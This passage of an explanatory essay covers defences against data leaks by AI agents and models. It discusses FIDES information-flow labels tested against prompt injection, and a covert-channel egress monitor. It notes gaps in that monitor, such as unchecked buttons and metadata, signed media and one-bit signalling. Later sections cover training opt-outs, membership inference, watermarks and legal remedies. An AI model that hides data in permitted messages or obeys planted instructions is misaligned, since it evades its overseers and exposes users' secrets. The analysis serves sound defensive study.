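Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what an item says. Suppose a user asks it to add a meeting to the calendar if any new email requests one. The main model can have a quarantined model answer yes or no, and read only that answer. The email can then influence the decision by at most one bit, which a policy may allow. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and names into a fixed format, and the main model passes them to the calendar without reading them.

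Before a tool runs, FIDES can require that the decision to use it came from trusted data and that everyone who will receive the information has permission to read it.

Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which is now long out of date. By their count, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without its policy checks, and never against FIDES with the checks on. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

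| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data therefore restored some of the usefulness lost to the checks, but the agent completed 50% of tasks on average, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Part of the gap came from GPT-4o's mistakes. With o1, a stronger model, completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. A better model can't close the whole gap, because some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES deliberately blocks many of these tasks because it can't distinguish a genuine instruction in an untrusted file from a planted one.

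The perfect security score depends partly on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't do this for attacks it hasn't seen, so it may trust a field that an attacker can change.

The formal guarantee is called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect of the steps the agent took. Write ≈ to mean "has the same public part as". Explicit secrecy requires that

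if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

So, for any fixed series of steps, changing the secrets can't change the public results. But the secrets may still affect which steps the agent takes. Suppose an agent refreshes a public web page only if a patient's test is positive. The request contains nothing from the patient's file, but anyone who sees the request can learn the test result.

Costa and colleagues concede this, and their model also excludes timing and the length of network messages. Noninterference would cover the agent's choice of steps, but they say it would essentially forbid the agent from using any tool with public effects after reading a secret. Few people would want an office assistant with that restriction.

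Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for developers. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats the tool's data as trusted and public. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse access by default, and it could leave a gap, as the misunderstanding over Anthropic's tests did. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should use a stricter default.

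### A budget for hidden bits

A looser approach accepts that an agent may try to hide data in permitted messages, and tries to limit how much. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, proposes a monitor that every outgoing message must pass through. The monitor puts text into a standard form and removes image detail that people would hardly notice and sounds that they can't hear. It can also send messages at fixed intervals so their timing reveals nothing.

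The monitor estimates how many suspect bits remain in each text message and subtracts them from a budget for the message's destination. The budget refills at a fixed rate, and once it runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages. With a budget of 100 bits that refills by 10 bits an hour, for example, a 512-bit key would take about 41 hours to leak.

Metere tested the monitor with 15 encoders, programs that hide data in different ways. Each was paired with a decoder that tries to recover the data. The table shows how much data got through with every protection on.

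| Medium | Encoders | Remaining capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Text and message timing | 10 | 0 |
| Images | 3 | 0 for two, up to 3 bits per image for one |
| Sound | 2 | 0 |

The exception used the average brightness of each image. Brightness would be useless if it were the same for every image, so the monitor rounds it to one of eight levels, which can carry log₂(8) = 3 bits per image.

The default settings protect much less. They let four of the nine encoders that hide data in text get their whole message through, although the monitor flagged every attempt. Metere chose these settings because the stronger steps might damage a legitimate table or block of code. Sending messages at fixed intervals also makes an agent slower to use.

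The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they seem, because Metere measured what particular encoders and decoders achieved, not the most that any could achieve. He acknowledges that some untested ways of hiding data in sound or images could survive, and that an agent can always signal one bit by sending a message or staying silent. He also has a commercial interest in the result, because his company, Enclawed, sells the system he designed and tested.

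The budget also limits only the bits that the monitor detects. A well-hidden message looks like ordinary text, so the monitor may not count it. A stricter monitor could count the bits in every choice of wording and content. At the common estimate of one bit per letter, a 1,000-letter email would then use 1,000 bits, so a 100-bit budget would block even one such email. Rewriting the email in standard wording would lower the count, but the agent's choice of what to say would still carry information.

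The monitor also has to cover every way out. Metere's text monitor doesn't check interactive buttons or the technical details attached to a message. A monitor on messages alone would not have detected the website lookups that carried data out of ChatGPT's sandbox. Media with an approved digital signature skip the image and sound steps, so a hijacked program that is allowed to sign its output could send hidden data until somebody restarts it.

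### A password and a terabyte

The best combination of these methods depends on how small a leak can be and still do harm. The table compares them for an agent that needs a password and an agent that works with a terabyte of patient records.

| Method | Main assumption | Password | Terabyte of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection out | Nobody leaves a path open | Can't leak, but can't be used on outside services | Can't leak, but people must carry results out |
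| Flow labels | All sources have the right labels | Goes only to the login tool | Go only to permitted readers, though the agent's choices may reveal single facts |
| Limit on outgoing data | The limit covers every path | Can leak in minutes | A full copy could take centuries, but a summary may not |

A random password of 12 letters and digits, with capitals counted separately, contains

12 × log₂(62) ≈ 71 bits.

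About 72 bits of data would leak in 12 minutes at one bit every ten seconds, the lowest of the Orange Book's thresholds. The brightness of 24 images could also carry that data.

It is therefore safer to have a separate program hold the password and log in when the agent asks, so the model never reads it. Anthropic's new rules for testing partners similarly require the keys that give access to its models to stay outside the test environment. The agent could still misuse the account while logged in, so the login program should also restrict what the agent can do.

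A size limit is more useful for protecting the terabyte. If the agent's reports and messages are limited to a total of 10 megabytes a day, sending the full terabyte would take about 274 years, however the agent encodes it.

But the most harmful facts may take up very little of that terabyte. Suppose the records cover a million patients and the agent sends one diagnosis for each. It needs about 20 bits to identify a patient and 10 bits to pick one of a thousand diagnoses. The full list takes 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes, under half the daily limit.

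The hospital can prevent this by limiting what the agent reads as well as what it sends. An agent that drafts letters for 20 patients a day needs only those patients' records, and a reference monitor on the database can block access to the rest. Flow labels can then keep the 20 records from going directly to outsiders. If the labels fail, the agent could leak those 20 records but not the other 999,980, because it never read them.

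## What can data rules, contracts and laws rely on?

Sandboxes and filters are meant to prevent leaks. Where they can't, the data's owner has to rely on other people's cooperation or on penalties, which usually require someone to show what happened.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

A US judge has treated a website's robots.txt file as only a request, but the file carries more legal weight in Europe. EU copyright law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections) unless the owner objects in a machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to find and obey these objections.

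A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, lets developers show that they comply. *Copyright & AI* (2026), published by a technology-industry lobby group, says signatories promise to follow robots.txt and any other protocol that a standards body adopts or that is "generally agreed" in EU-level discussions. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* calls the several candidate protocols a fragmented landscape. The European Commission consulted on a list of protocols until January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols* (2026). A workshop in June ended in disagreement, and the Commission delayed the next one.

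The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has spent nearly two years on a shared vocabulary for these objections. The current draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), distinguishes between training a generative model on a page, giving the page to a model that is answering a question, and listing it in search results. A site can allow or refuse each use, or leave it unspecified. If two statements conflict, the refusal takes precedence. Keller and Thomson's December 2025 version gave August 2026 as the target for submitting the vocabulary for publication, but there is still no consensus on the categories in the September draft.

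On October 30, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a simpler opt-out, which Kelley proposes in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A few lines in robots.txt would refuse AI training by every crawler at once, so a site would no longer need to list crawlers by name. Kelley works for Anthropic, and the IETF has not endorsed the proposal. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks it may still become the standard in practice, because all four companies have committed to supporting it by 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the company's support as voluntary.

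The same lines won't have quite the same effect everywhere. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Google will also apply them to grounding, in which Gemini fetches pages to support its answers. Cooper regrets that the proposal has no matching signal for search, because many publishers want to appear in search results but not in training data.

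Some people object to data access controls altogether. Noble (2026), writing for EFF in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, argues that automated access to public information is a central benefit of an open internet because it helps people find, preserve and analyse that information.

### Do crawlers obey?

*Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025) provides the best measurement of whether bots obey robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University changed the robots.txt files on the university's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge crawlers, found that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% in the last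 quarter of 2024. TollBit's count could be too high, because the company has a commercial interest in the problem, or too low, because crawlers that pose as ordinary visitors are hard to count.

Both measurements predate the EU's enforcement powers, which began on August 2, 2026. According to 高 (2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), the Commission's AI Office can now fine model developers and have a model withdrawn. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Signatories to the code must also publish information about the crawlers they use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). That should make it easier to link a non-compliant crawler to its owner, provided the crawler identifies itself accurately. In October, Creative Commons still complained of "no respect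 for existing tools" in *Key Issues* (2026), but gave no measurements.

Keller and Thomson's draft vocabulary leaves each recipient to choose whether to follow a preference, and they warn that "preferences are not a security mechanism".

### A signal stays at its address

Even if every developer obeyed Kelley's signal, a gap would remain, because the signal applies to paths on a website. If a newspaper refuses training but a reader pastes one of its articles into a forum that allows it, a developer can obey both sites' robots.txt files and still train on the article. Keller and Thomson point out that a robots.txt preference shows only that a server expressed it, not who owns the text. A photographer whose pictures appear on a client's site may have no say in that site's file.

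One remedy is to attach the objection to the work. Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* describes a Commission-funded study of an EU registry based on digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the content. A fingerprint stays the same when somebody renames a file, converts its format or makes a near-identical copy, so it would probably match the pasted article. A translation or thorough paraphrase, however, would probably have a different fingerprint. The registry also would not establish who owns a work, so it would need another way to deal with false claims.

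Keller and Thomson's draft also contains an unsettled proposal that anyone who distributes a trained model should pass on the preferences attached to its training data. This resembles the flow labels used for agents and may have the same label creep, since a model trained on a billion pages could inherit a restriction from any of them.

EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and the AI Office began enforcing this in August, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. The Commission's template asks for the main web domains a developer collected from, not a list of works. A newspaper may learn from the summary that a developer crawled its site, but not whether the developer used a copy of its article posted on a forum.

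### Showing that a model was trained on a work

Lampson observed in 1973 that a leak usually leaves no sign. Training on somebody's work can be just as hard to detect from outside. The Hungarian publisher Like Company has sued Google, claiming in part that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's news articles. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the EU's Court of Justice in November that nothing supported that claim.

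The usual test for whether a model was trained on a particular text is membership inference. A model tends to give text it was trained on a higher probability than similar text it has never seen, so the tester looks for passages the model predicts unusually well. Researchers score these tests by how often they rank a passage from the training data above one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

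In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues found that existing tests of whether a text was in a model's training data barely beat guessing in most settings, on models with up to 12 billion weights. This is partly because passages outside the training data often share long phrases with passages inside it. In 2025, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried a much stronger method, which compares the suspect model with many others trained on known selections of data. Its AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1, was still below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider could rarely afford to train the comparison models needed to test a commercial model this way.

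Some earlier tests had looked better than they were. Researchers had often taken the unseen passages from a later period, so a test could succeed by relying on dates and new words. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that methods which never used the model did better than the published tests.

A court would also want to know how often the test gives a positive result for a developer who didn't train on the disputed work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that testers generally can't measure this rate. They would need the same model trained without the work, and nobody outside the company can make one.

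Their solution is for owners to prepare before publishing. An owner writes 1,000 random markers, picks one by lot to include in the published text, and keeps the other 999 secret. A model that never saw the text has no reason to prefer the published marker, so the chance that it ranks that marker first is

1/1,000 = 0.1%.

This false-alarm rate follows from the lottery, so calculating it requires no knowledge of how the developer trained the model. The test can still miss a guilty developer, because these markers can be left behind as easily as canary strings. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted invented sequences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Medium-length sequences repeated 100 times were undetectable. Longer ones repeated 1,000 times gave a detection score of 0.75, but a developer who removes duplicates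 would delete most of those copies.

Verbatim recitation is stronger evidence. If a model reproduces several pages of a novel, coincidence isn't a plausible explanation, although the model may have learned them from a fan's website rather than the book.

### Text that leaves a trace

A statistical watermark spreads the marker through every sentence, so cutting one odd string doesn't remove it. A common design for language-model text uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before each new word. The model then slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

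A student model trained on the marked text picks up part of the preference. If it had never seen such text, about half its words should be green. Suppose 55% are. In a sample of *n* words, chance would produce *n*/2 greens on average, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2, so the excess measured in standard deviations is

*z* = (0.55*n* − 0.5*n*) / (√*n*/2) = 0.1√*n*.

With 100 words, *z* = 1, which happens by luck about one time in six. With 2,000 words, *z* ≈ 4.5, which happens by luck less than once in 200,000 times. The calculation assumes that the words are independent evidence, so the tester has to avoid counting the same phrase repeatedly.

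In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected that a model had been fine-tuned on watermarked text, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

The method suits companies that sell a model's answers better than it suits newspapers, because the company's model already chooses the words. EU transparency rules now require developers to mark AI-generated content, and Uuk reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text. If such a mark survives training, it could help show that a rival distilled the model. But the rival can weaken the mark by paraphrasing the answers first. Showing that a model's text was in the training data also doesn't prove that the rival broke any terms to get it, since people often post chatbot answers online.

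### The enzyme dispute

A dispute in autumn 2026 shows how little outsiders may be able to settle when nobody planted a marker. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN (October 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*) that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on users'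 transcripts and that its biology team can't read them, according to The New York Times (September 2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

The match between the findings is some evidence of a leak, but its strength depends on how likely a match was without one:

odds of a leak after the match = odds before × P(match | leak) / P(match | no leak).

The enzyme system exists in nature, and its genes are in databases that others can search. If a capable search had a 20% chance of finding the system unaided, the match can multiply the odds of a leak by at most five. That would raise an initial 1 in 100 probability of a leak to at most about 1 in 20. If the Copenhagen files had included an invented catalogue number and the same number had appeared in Claude's results, the chance of such a match without a leak would have been close to zero.

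Outsiders can check that the system is in the databases, compare the two descriptions, and ask the Copenhagen team for dated files that show when it shared the work. Those files could establish who was first, but not how Claude's agents found the system. Establishing that requires Anthropic's training data, its record of who opened which transcripts, and the instructions its staff gave the agents. An independent auditor with access to all of these could test the company's reply, but without one the public has to decide whether to believe it.

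### Drawing the line at the weights

A rule is easier to enforce when the forbidden act is visible. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (October 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad, but doesn't cover giving foreigners access to one through a website, app or programming interface. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk (October 2026, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

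The rule therefore depends on the channel. A company needs permission to install a restricted model on a server in Singapore, but a customer in Singapore can query the same model in Shanghai without permission and get the same answers. If the aim were to keep foreigners from learning what the model can tell them, the exemption would defeat it. The exemption would also leave foreigners able to distill the model by training another one on its answers.

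The line makes more sense as a way to keep control of the weights, since a company that only answers questions can still refuse a customer or switch the service off. Inspectors can also look for weights on a foreign server, but they would have to read every conversation to enforce a ban on transferring "knowledge" through answers. The exemption for published models follows the same logic, since their weights are already beyond control.

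### Contracts, damages and deletion

Contracts can forbid things that copyright allows, such as using facts for certain purposes, and they can give the owner a right to inspect the other side's records. But they bind only the people who agree to them. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge held that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not bar Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. Later that year, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, another federal judge rejected claims based on X's terms, reasoning that X was trying to create a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users.

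Once an owner can prove a breach, money may be enough to deter the next one. A penalty *F* deters a developer who would gain *G* only if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of having to pay. Anthropic paid roughly $3,000 a book to settle *Bartz*. If a second-hand copy costs $10, a penalty of that size would make piracy unprofitable even if developers had to pay only once in 300 times. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a model developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in sales, that is €1.5 billion, but if the chance of having to pay is 1%, it deters only a gain of less than €15 million. Better records of training data may therefore do more than larger fines, because they raise *p*.

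A fine alone lets the developer keep the model, but the US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without properly asking them. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those pictures and swear that it had. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

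Deleting a model removes everything it learned from the data, in whatever form, so the regulator doesn't have to find a particular face or fact in the weights. But the regulator must know which models used the data, and it learns this mainly from the company. The orders also concerned fairly small systems. Deleting a large language model because of one disputed archive would also destroy everything it learned from lawful sources, and a court may find that disproportionate. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, not its models. A deletion order also can't reach copies of the weights that others have downloaded, and it may miss a student model that learned from the deleted one.

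### How the data was acquired, or what the model reveals

Rules on acquisition apply before the information changes form. A download log or a receipt can show that a company took a book from a pirate library, and it remains good evidence after training has turned the book into model weights. A judge doesn't have to decide what the model has memorized. Under these rules, a developer also knows in advance what it may do and has a reason to buy a licence.

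Rules on how training data is acquired don't keep out text that a developer can also get lawfully, as Anthropic did by buying and scanning books. They also do little about facts that a model infers from other documents, or about a hospital that had every right to train on its own patients' letters.

Rules on what a model may reveal apply however the model learned it, and outsiders can check compliance by asking the model questions. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a study paid for by Meta, argues that the output stage may be the more effective place to protect creators, since copyright still covers what a trained system generates. Meta would benefit from looser rules on training, but the argument doesn't depend on who paid for it. The main objection is that a creator can lose income without any recognisable copying. For example, a chatbot that reports a newspaper's facts in new words may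 keep readers from visiting the newspaper's site.

A rule on what a model may contain, even if the model never outputs it, is harder to apply. Two courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that song lyrics a model had memorised were copies inside the model. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on.

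In his advice in the Google case, Szpunar considers training on protected works generally lawful under the text and data mining exception. For articles that a chatbot fetches to answer a question, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his test in two parts. The first is whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall. The second is whether the answer only reports facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The judges have not yet ruled and don't have to follow him.

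That test suits newspapers, because copyright does not protect facts. It would not protect a patient's diagnosis, which is a fact. A hospital may lawfully hold a letter containing the diagnosis, so the patient needs a rule against revealing it in any words. The patient could then complain about a disclosure without proving what the model was trained on, but only if they found out about the disclosure.
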